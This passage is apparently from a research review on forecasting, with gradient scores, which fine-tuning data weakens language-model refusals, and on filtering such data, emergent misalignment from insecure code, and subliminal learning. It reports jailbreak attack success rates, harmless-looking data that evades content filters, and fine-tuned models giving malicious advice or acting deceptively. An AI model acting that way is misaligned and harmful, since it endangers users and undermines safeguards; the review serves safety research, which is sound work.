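The two scores picked about equally damaging examples, and both sets came close to the 3.55 for openly harmful examples. This confirms the main result of He and colleagues with a different set of requests and a different judge. But one of the scores contains no information about harm, so their two-sided score may work partly because it picks unusual examples in general.

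The two scores seem to find different kinds of damage. Guan and colleagues took models trained on each selection and trained them further on clinical questions and answers. The harmfulness of the model trained on the two-sided selection fell to between 1.62 and 2.13, depending on the learning rate, while the other model's stayed between 2.78 and 3.39. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31. They did not report results for the examples ranked lowest by self-influence, the test that revealed a problem with He and colleagues' simpler score.

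Content filters are of little use against either selection method because the selected examples contain nothing overtly harmful. Guan and colleagues ran their 100 examples through LlamaGuard, GraniteGuard and WildGuard, three models built to detect unsafe text. None of the three flagged any of these examples, though each flagged between 91 and 95 of 100 openly harmful ones.

Studies describe risky data differently. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly by a score based on the model's internal activations, using newer models from the Llama and Qwen families. It found that open-ended questions with longer answers did the most damage. Lists, sums, one-word answers and long open-ended answers have little in common on the surface except that they all show a model answering a question directly. A rule about format that works for one model and dataset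 may therefore fail on others. Zhang and colleagues also criticise gradient scores as noisy.

### When random examples do as much damage

All these results assume that some harmless-looking examples do much more damage than others. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute how much these differences matter. They argue that gradient conflict, where some examples push the weights against the model's safety training, is not the main reason ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.

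They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples at a time. They started from the model as released and from two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. For each version, they compared 100 random examples with the 100 that should conflict least with safety according to each of two gradient rankings. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by GPT-4o mini.

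| Version of the model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful answers | Lowest by Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The released model had an ASR of about 6% before fine-tuning, and the other two had 0%. Fine-tuning on even the examples ranked safest raised it above 52% in every case. A low score on these rankings therefore doesn't guarantee that a dataset is safe to train on, which limits their use for approving datasets.

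The results are weaker evidence against using gradients to rank examples. Choosing the examples least similar to harmful answers lowered the ASR in all three versions, once by nearly 29 points. The other ranking lowered it in two versions and raised it in the third. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not necessary for it. Their data support that conclusion better than their stronger claim to have ruled out gradient conflict as the primary cause. They also say that the most conflicting examples did comparable damage, but their table has no results for those examples, so readers cannot compare the two ends of the ranking.

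The first ranking is also a weak test of the method it is meant to represent. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the ranking measures similarity to harmful answers without subtracting similarity to refusals. This is the simpler score that He and colleagues had found unreliable. In their experiment, the bottom 100 examples by that score gave an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 3.8% for the bottom 100 by the two-sided score, which does subtract similarity to refusals. A fairer test would have used the two-sided score on the newer models.

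Even a perfect ranking could have beaten random selection by less in these experiments than in those of He and colleagues, because random examples did much more damage here. Training on random Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 63% to 83%, compared with the 13.0% that He and colleagues reported. Both groups trained all the weights with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so the training settings do not explain the gap. The harmful requests are probably not the main reason either, because Guan and colleagues used the same requests as Guo and colleagues and found that random Alpaca examples left Llama-2-7B-Chat about as safe as before. Of the remaining differences, the model is a likelier explanation than the judge, because He and colleagues also found that random examples did more damage to Llama-3-8B-Chat than to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

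The fine-tuning also lowered the released model's MMLU score, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. A loss this large suggests that the weights moved a long way in directions that had little to do with the data, so a forecast based on the starting gradients may not apply. With LoRA, the same model kept an MMLU score of 68.2% and its ASR was only 2.4%, though the ASR reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues did not compare high-ranked and low-ranked examples under LoRA, where differences between examples might matter more.

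Chance may account for some of the smaller differences in their table, because they ran each experiment with only two random seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained models on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The gap of about nine points between random and low-ranked examples for the most heavily safety-trained model is no larger than that range. The gap of 29 points is harder to attribute to chance, though He and colleagues saw standard deviations of about 20 points in some of their runs on 100 examples.

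### Late layers and the first words of a reply

Guo and colleagues propose instead that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that training disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence is that curvature rises sharply in the last layer, so small changes to the weights there have a large effect on refusals.

They also measured how strongly the model favoured words of refusal or compliance just before it wrote the first word of a reply, by converting the hidden state at each layer into word predictions. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up higher.

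In another test, they copied the last layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the last layer causes the change. But the test can't locate the cause, because only a final rescaling and the conversion into words come after the last layer. Copying that layer's output should restore almost the whole preference even if the change began in a much earlier layer.

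In their experiments on repairing the models, starting each reply with an apology, without changing any weights, lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with about 10,000. Training on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. The models could probably still recognise harmful requests, or they would not have recovered so easily. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the activations of Llama-3-8B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the activations for harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart, but the model's tendency to comply had increased.

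This explanation is compatible with gradient forecasting. If refusals depend on a small part of the computation that controls the first words of a reply, then almost any example that teaches a model to start answering immediately could weaken them. That would explain why random data can be enough. Some examples could still weaken refusals more than others, and the two-sided score is meant to measure that difference. The late-layer account covers where the change takes place, but not how to rank the training data.

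An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that the content of the data does matter. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This weakened its safety much less than training on the original answers did, and after one epoch on its own Dolly answers the model was slightly safer than before. The training procedure alone therefore did not cause most of the damage.

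The one-step formula predicts a result like this. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so their gradients tend to be small and to cancel when averaged, and the weights barely move. The same reasoning is also consistent with the view of Guo and colleagues, because the original answers may do more damage simply by moving the weights further. Separating the two explanations would require training on high-ranked and low-ranked examples until the weights had moved equally far, then comparing the refusals.

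## Does removing the flagged examples keep a model safer?

Fine-tuning on only the 100 highest-scoring examples shows that they can weaken refusals on their own, but not that removing them from a large dataset would help. In a dataset of a million examples, those hundred account for very few of the training steps, and thousands of milder examples may do the same damage without them. Refusals elsewhere in the data may also counteract the hundred. Removing the high-scoring examples and training on the rest is a harder test of a score, because it succeeds only if those examples cause a good part of the damage in the full mixture. The test needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can itself change a model's safety.

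### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues ran this test, with the control, on Tulu 3. They used SimpleLoRIF to compare each example with unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset, removed the most similar 20% (about 188,000 examples), and named the remainder SafeTulu. The scores are a forecast because the gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B before any of the training runs, and the unsafe answers came from an existing dataset rather than from a run that had gone wrong.

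They trained three small models and one with eight billion weights on SafeTulu, using three random seeds for each. For comparison, they also trained the models on all of Tulu 3 and on three other versions with 20% removed. One version left out random examples, another left out the examples a language model graded least safe, and the third left out those with the highest two-sided scores by the method of He and colleagues.

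The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on two jailbreak tests, as judged by a safety classifier. GCG is an automated single-turn test and ActorBreaker is a multi-turn test.

| Model | Test | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | GCG | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GCG | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
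| Olmo 2 1B | GCG | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | ActorBreaker | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ActorBreaker | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

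SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in all eight rows. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 22% on GCG, which is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. In absolute terms, the GCG rate fell by 10.7 points for Qwen, 7.7 for the small Llama model, 7.0 for Olmo and 4.7 for the larger Llama model. Random removal accounts for 2.0 of the 4.7 points for the larger Llama model, but it did not help the small models much, and two of them did worse with it.

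The ActorBreaker results are weaker. The rates fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points, and the standard errors for Qwen and the larger Llama model are large enough that either drop alone could be due to chance. The fall across all four models is more convincing, although all four were trained on the same filtered dataset.

A model could also do better on these tests by refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. Reddy and colleagues checked this with ORBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Training on SafeTulu lowered this rate slightly for three of the four models compared with training on all of Tulu 3, but raised it by 2.7 to 5.5 points for three of the four compared with removing examples at random. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. Scores for mathematics, coding and medical questions mostly stayed within a few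 points of those from training on the full dataset.

These comparisons are all between fine-tuned models, without the ASR of each model before fine-tuning. They show that SafeTulu either does less damage than Tulu 3 or gives more protection, but not that it preserves the safety a model started with. Reddy and colleagues are affiliated with DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that filtering works, but they have released the dataset, so others can repeat the training.

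### Why did the two-sided score do so little?

The two-sided score had found the 100 most damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly, but using it to remove a fifth of Tulu 3 hardly changed the attack success rate. This is surprising because SafeTulu uses the one-sided version, similarity to unsafe answers alone, which He and colleagues had found unreliable.

The two filters also differed in other ways. SimpleLoRIF uses the gradient of the whole example, while He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of the answer. SimpleLoRIF also compares each example with many clusters of unsafe answers instead of one average, and its safe anchor uses SafeRLHF's safe answers instead of refusals. Reddy and colleagues did not vary these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

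Zhang and colleagues also got modest results when they used the two-sided score for removal. They took 10,000 Alpaca examples, removed the top 20%, and trained three models on the rest. On a set of direct harmful requests, the ASR fell from 61.8% to 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.8% to 17.8% for Llama-3-8B, and from 61.8% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Their own activation-based filter reduced the three rates to 32.5%, 14.3% and 26.8%. The experiment had no random-removal control. They also ran it on Dolly, but those results deserve little weight because some rows are identical for different models, probably through a copying error.

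### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of Tulu 3 they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on GCG.

| Share removed | Language-model judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With gradient filtering, the ASR fell until 20% of the data was removed, but at 40% it was slightly higher than with no filtering. The researchers suggest that the filter runs out of damaging examples and starts removing ones that support safety. The judge's filter reached this point at about 10%, so they infer that gradients identify a larger pool of damaging data. That inference depends mostly on the results at 20% and 40%, because the two filters differed by only 1.3 points at 5% and 10%, within the standard errors.

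The rise at 40% is a problem for the score. The second fifth of the ranking has higher scores than everything below it, so removing it should have lowered the ASR a little further, but the ASR rose by 8.7 points. Some of the rise may come from losing so much data, and there was no random-removal control at 40% to check this. If data loss doesn't explain the rise, this part of the ranking must contain many examples that protect the model. The scores also don't show how much to remove, so finding the best share required training and testing models on several filtered versions of the data.

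Refusals may be part of the explanation. Gradient filtering removed 20% of the data overall, but 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two safety subsets of Tulu 3. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal of a harmful request. Without a safe anchor, a refusal can score as high as a harmful answer. The judge removed similar shares of the two subsets, 33% and 44%. It assessed the request and answer together, so it could mark an example as unsafe even when the answer was a refusal.

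### What the removed examples have in common

The gradient filter distinguished between kinds of data that the judge treated alike. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three mathematics subsets, while the gradient filter removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%.

Within subsets, Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common among the removed examples than among the rest. In NuminaMath, where solutions include Python code and its output, error messages were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples. In PersonaHub, simple requests to write a Python function were also 1.7 times as common, while problems about calculus or differential equations were only half as common. Word problems solved by a chain of plain arithmetic were more likely to be removed than those solved with explicit algebra.

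Short, direct solutions may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. But length alone does not explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven main subsets. Reddy and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They suggest, for example, removing only the examples that contain error messages and training again to test whether those messages weaken safety, but they did not run this experiment. They also used only one target set, and a different collection of unsafe answers might flag different data.

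### Removing planted harmful examples

In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested removal in an easier setting, where harmful examples make up a known part of the dataset. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data might face such a mixture.

Their score does not use the loss on harmful answers. It measures how training would change the first word of the model's reply to a harmful request. Refusals often begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so they define a safety score S as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". (A logit is the number that a model converts into a token's probability.) The score of a training example z is then

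score(z) = ⟨g(z), ∇S⟩

where g(z) is the example's gradient after the optimiser has rescaled it. Training moves the weights in the direction of −g(z), so a positive score means that a step on z lowers S and makes the model more likely to comply. This is much like the remedy suggested earlier in the chemistry example.

Hu and colleagues prove that such a score approximates how much safer the model would be if z were left out of training. The main term is proportional to the learning rate, and the error is proportional to the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. The approximation is therefore good only when the number of steps times the learning rate is small, which again limits how far the weights can move. The proof also averages over the weights the model passes through during training, while the practical score uses only the starting weights and one harmful request. The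 choice of request seems to matter little, since scores from a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

To decide how many examples to remove, the researchers train on the whole dataset and test the model's safety. If the model fails, they look for a group of examples with unusually high scores, remove it, and train again from the original weights. They adjust the cutoff and repeat if necessary. The scores are forecasts, but the researchers decide whether to filter only after they have trained and tested a model.

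In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on a mix of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summary examples. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Harmful examples in the mixture | No defence | Llama Guard filter | Extra safety examples | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 98% | 7% | 93% | 1% |
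| Red-teaming dialogues | 16% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Identity-shift examples | 75% | 53% | 8% | 1% |

The identity-shift examples, from Qi and colleagues, weaken safety without containing anything openly harmful. GradShield had its largest advantage over Llama Guard, a content filter, on these examples. On the red-teaming dialogues, adding safety examples to the training data worked better than filtering. Summary quality stayed about the same with GradShield. When half the dataset was harmful, one round of filtering left an attack success rate of 26%, and a second round reduced it to 1%.

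These effects are large, but the planted examples differ sharply from dialogue summaries, and their scores often form a separate group. Tulu 3 has no such known group of harmful examples, so GradShield's results are weak evidence of how well it would filter an ordinary dataset.

The score also depends on the model used to compute it. When Hu and colleagues used a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and the final models became unsafe.

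### Ranking a whole dataset by risk

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gradient score can rank all the examples in a dataset by risk. Like Nayak and colleagues in their ten-group experiment, they divided the data by score and trained a separate model on each group, rather than removing examples from a mixture.

Their score, SQSD, compares each example's update with how the weights moved in two earlier training runs. They fine-tune one copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples, which gives a danger direction. They train another copy to prefer safe answers, which gives a safety direction. An example's score is the cosine of its update with the danger direction minus the cosine with the safety direction, summed over the model's weight matrices.

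Because inner products are symmetric, the danger part of the score also estimates, apart from the scaling, whether training on unsafe data would make the example's own answer more likely.

Wang and colleagues scored examples from Dolly and Alpaca and formed five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on each Dolly group. The reward model is a pretrained model that scores the safety of the text itself.

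| Score | Group 1 (riskiest) | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Two-sided score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In tests of three models on two datasets with two danger directions, SQSD ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings. The two-sided score and the reward model each did so in one of six. But the reward model's average gap between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, almost as large as SQSD's 49.9. At least some of the risk in these datasets is therefore visible in the text.

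Dividing each update by its length was essential to the ranking. Without this step, the Dolly group ranked riskiest had answers averaging 12 tokens and an ASR of 13.1%, and the ranking no longer matched the groups' ASRs. Wang and colleagues trace this length bias to the first and last tokens of an answer. Both tend to have a high loss in short answers, which have few other tokens to bring the average down. Training on the shortest answers gave an ASR of 1.8%, so short answers were not especially dangerous.

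SQSD scores also transferred between models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B put the groups in the right order for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The result of 10 out of 12 depends partly on hindsight, however. Wang and colleagues measure the danger part of the score on a checkpoint from a pilot fine-tuning run, not on the untouched model. The checkpoint usually comes from late in the run, when the model's safety is changing quickly. When the scores from their first choice of checkpoint did not predict the damage consistently, they sometimes chose another. They list three of the ten successful settings as cases where they switched, so the count would have been 7 out of 12 if they had kept their first choice throughout. Someone who has not yet trained on the five groups cannot tell when to switch.

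## Can gradients foresee behaviour far from the training data?

The filters in the previous section targeted data that makes a model comply with harmful requests, an effect researchers already knew to test for. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to answer coding requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for. Some of the models then gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for teaching or security research.

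The effect does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. But measured rates are hard to compare. They depend on a small set of test questions, the judge and the cutoff, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of its training data. With a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that resembled the coding data, misaligned answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose. A forecast made with a target set of standard questions could therefore correctly predict almost no change on those questions and still miss the misalignment that appears with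 the other prompt.

### Insecure code before and after fine-tuning

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Reddy and colleagues compared insecure and secure code with the harmful answers of two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral-Small-24B. A Claude model picked out the clearly misaligned answers as the target set. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure examples by their average gradient similarity to the targets.

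The table gives the AUC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones. "Before" and "after" refer to the model used to measure the gradients, but the harmful answers always came from the fine-tuned models.

| Gradients measured on | Harmful answers from | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
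| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The results after fine-tuning are attributions. The results before fine-tuning are closer to a forecast, but they use answers that nobody could have collected before fine-tuning. Even with those answers, the scores barely separated the two kinds of code in Qwen and ranked secure code slightly higher in Mistral. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection appears only once a model has become misaligned.

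The small differences before fine-tuning are probably not all noise. If the code examples were independent, chance would typically move an AUC based on this many examples by only about 0.005. Even a slight difference between examples can matter when judging a whole dataset, because averaging reduces the noise but not the difference. However, an investigator who treated a higher average score as a warning would have been right about Qwen and wrong about Mistral.

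The high AUC in the fine-tuned Mistral model may also reflect familiarity with the examples. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), fine-tuning Qwen on insecure code reduced its total loss on an average insecure answer from 105 to 18. Gradients on examples a model has just learned are likely to differ from those on unfamiliar ones, whether or not the examples are harmful. The target answers were familiar too, because the model had written them itself.

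The tests across models give mixed evidence on this point. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the order reversed, and secure code scored higher in 75% of pairs. A score that mainly measured harm should not have depended so much on which model wrote the answers. But the fine-tuned Mistral model separated the two kinds of code almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own. Repeating the test with the models' harmless answers as targets would show how much of the separation comes from familiarity.

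Reddy and colleagues also measured gradients in five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder that had not been trained on insecure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.549 with 3 billion, 0.573 with 7 billion and 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion. Even with 14 billion weights, ranking by gradients put the secure example first in 41% of pairs.

Gradients taken before fine-tuning were good enough to build SafeTulu. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model and its stage of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted later alignment scores from activations before fine-tuning, so the original model may still contain useful information in a form other than gradients.

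### The same code with a different request

The teaching version of the insecure-code data is a hard test for any forecast. It pairs the same answers with different requests, but only the original data causes misalignment. A filter that uses only the answers cannot distinguish the two datasets. Gradients might, because the request affects how the model processes the answer and the probability it assigns to each token.

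Giordani compared the gradients of 400 examples from each dataset on two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model and the instruction-tuned model, which was further trained to act as an assistant. Neither had been trained on insecure code. He used only the gradient for the output projection of the last attention layer, a set of about 26 million weights. In the instruction-tuned model, gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions.

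Giordani takes this as a sign that the two datasets would push the model in different and perhaps opposing directions. But the evidence for opposition is weak, because he subtracted the overall average gradient before computing the cosines. Suppose the average gradient is (10, 1) for one dataset and (10, −1) for the other. Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the weights in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the overall average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. When the two groups are the same size, this subtraction makes their averages exact opposites if they differ at all.

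The comparison therefore shows that the datasets' gradients differ before fine-tuning, but not that we can use them to tell which dataset is dangerous. Testing that would require comparing both datasets with a target set. Giordani calls the evidence circumstantial and warns that structural differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern.

His other measurements illustrate why a target set of only harmful answers can mislead, as it did in He and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced Qwen's total loss on a set of toxic answers by 30%, but also reduced the loss on harmless answers from Alpaca by 34%.

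### Which bad advice does the most damage?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used a target that contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education, with a separate model for each subject. They then asked each model 44 general questions, ten times each, and had another model rate how well the answers fitted human values. The target gradient gave opposite signs to answers rated worse and better than the average for their question. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel, much as they do in the two-sided score.

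To test the scores, they removed some of the training examples and trained new models on the rest. After training on all the career advice, about 45% of answers to the general questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence reduced this to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% hardly changed the rate. These scores used an approximate inverse Hessian, but plain cosine similarity did almost as well.

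Another experiment tested the whole ranking by sorting the career advice into ten equal groups by influence and training a model on each. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. This is much better evidence than an AUC for separating two kinds of training data, because it measures the effect of training on each group.

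When half the advice was good and half bad, the content filter WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), while the influence scores were less accurate (AUC 0.917). Yet removing the examples with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard ranked highest.

The most influential examples were often absurd. One advised a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommended that a software engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course. Influence correlated moderately with ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was, but selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. Part of the difference in misalignment may also come from how well a model learned to give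 bad advice. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad advice on the original subject from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

All the gradients came from a model that had already become misaligned, so the scores can be used to explain the first run but to forecast only later ones. After a bad run, someone could use them to revise the data, though the reduction from 45% to 40% suggests that removing the worst examples would not be enough. For a model that has not been trained yet, another model's scores would be closer to a true forecast. Such scores usually had some predictive value, but less than the model's own. On the career and education data, some pairs of models ranked the examples in roughly opposite orders.

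### A theorem about subliminal learning

Unlike insecure code and bad advice, which have visible faults, the training data in subliminal learning contains no visible trace of the behaviour it passes on. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher model with some trait generates unrelated data, and a student model trains on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers alone, the student sometimes shares the obsession.

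Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how this can happen. It concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights and each take one small gradient step. The argument below is for a student that learns by minimising squared error.

1. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's trait loss, which is low when a model shows the trait. The teacher's step changes its weights by −εg, where ε is small.
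2. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about −εJg, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
3. The student is still at the starting weights and learns to copy the teacher's new outputs. The gradient of half its squared error is εJᵀJg, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J.
4. With learning rate η, the student's step changes the trait loss by about −ηε⟨g, JᵀJg⟩ = −ηε|Jg|².

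A squared length is never negative, so to a first approximation the student's step either lowers the trait loss or leaves it unchanged. In this case, the gradient similarity in the one-step formula cannot be negative, whatever the inputs are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the same point with the kernel JJᵀ, which is positive semi-definite, so multiplying a change in the outputs by it never gives a vector that has a negative inner product with that change.

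Suppose g is (1, 2) and ε is 0.01, so the teacher's weights move by (−0.01, −0.02). On an unrelated input with output gradient (3, −1), the teacher's output falls by 0.01 × (3 − 2) = 0.01. The student's loss gradient on this input is (0.03, −0.01), so with a learning rate of 0.1 its weights move by (−0.003, 0.001). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the trait loss still falls by 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. On an input with output gradient (2, −1), the teacher's output does not change, so the student's weights do not move.

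The shared starting weights matter because they give both models the same J. If J differs, the squared length becomes an inner product of two different vectors, which can be positive or negative. The student also has to train on the teacher's unaltered outputs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect.

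The theorem covers only one step and does not give a minimum size for the effect or guarantee that a lower trait loss will change behaviour. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the pattern continues over about 300 steps in a small network. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three other outputs on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

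The student's gradients were similar to those for recognising digits on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of the gradient at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before. Tiny similarities can therefore add up to a large change in behaviour. They are also easy to miss, because the projection that LESS uses typically changes a cosine by about 0.011, which is more than the average similarity here.

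The theorem fits language models less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found only a weak gradient signal in number sequences from a teacher model that loved cats. In three language models, the student picked up the preference when trained using LoRA with Adam, but not when all the weights were trained. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss, but the student did not pick up the preference. Since the theorem assumes plain gradient steps, it can be at most part of the explanation for language models.

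Gradients can sometimes show how much of a trait will pass from a teacher to a student. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers that classified digits correctly but confused trousers with sandals. The students learned only from the teachers' outputs on digits. Zhang and Chen used the output gradients and the teacher's change in weights to calculate what fraction of the change behind the confusion was visible in the digit outputs. For two convolutional networks, both this fraction and the students' confusion were close to zero. For a small ordinary network, the fraction was 0.11 and the student made the mistake 41% as often as the teacher. For a simulated quantum network, the figures were 0.73 and 95%. The measure ranked the three kinds of network correctly but greatly underestimated the effect in the small ordinary network.

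This calculation could serve as a forecast because it can be done without training the student. But it requires the teacher's weights and knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Someone who has only the number sequences would have no reason to include cats in the target set.

### Why a few examples change outputs elsewhere

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study how much fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on other inputs, in any direction, without choosing a behaviour in advance. They call this change spillover and measure it as half the average squared change in the outputs.

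A small linear model shows how training on one example can change the outputs for unrelated inputs. Suppose the example has output gradient (3, 4) and training has to raise its output by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights only along (3, 4), so it must change them by (0.12, 0.16). This also raises the output by 0.12 for an unrelated input with gradient (1, 0), and by 0.32 for one with gradient (0, 2). An input's output stays the same only if its gradient is perpendicular to (3, 4), as (4, −3) is. In a model with many weights, most inputs could in principle have gradients perpendicular to the training example's, but training does nothing to make them so.

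With more training examples, the weights can move in any combination of the examples' output gradients. Awasthi and colleagues call this set of directions the fine-tuning tangent space. They define the overlap γ by taking a unit step in each of these directions, finding the root-mean-square change in the outputs on the other inputs, and keeping the smallest value. Their theorem is

spillover ≥ c × (γ × r ÷ σ)²

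where r is the size of the initial error on the training examples, σ is the most that a unit step can change the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. Correcting the error requires moving the weights by at least about r ÷ σ, and each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ.

In a nonlinear model, the output gradients change during training, so the weights can drift out of the original tangent space. The proof assumes that these gradients change slowly and that the initial error is small enough to keep training in the lazy regime. Under these assumptions, the drift grows with the square of the initial error and the main movement grows linearly, so the drift cannot cancel the spillover when the error is small.

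Keeping the weights close to their starting point does not necessarily prevent spillover, where fine-tuning on some inputs changes a model's behaviour on others. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a small model with one attention layer, trained on artificial data from two groups of inputs. They fine-tuned it on relabelled examples from one group and measured the change on the other. Spillover grew with the number of directions the groups shared. Penalising weight movement kept the weights closer to their starting point, but spillover stayed large when the groups shared many directions.

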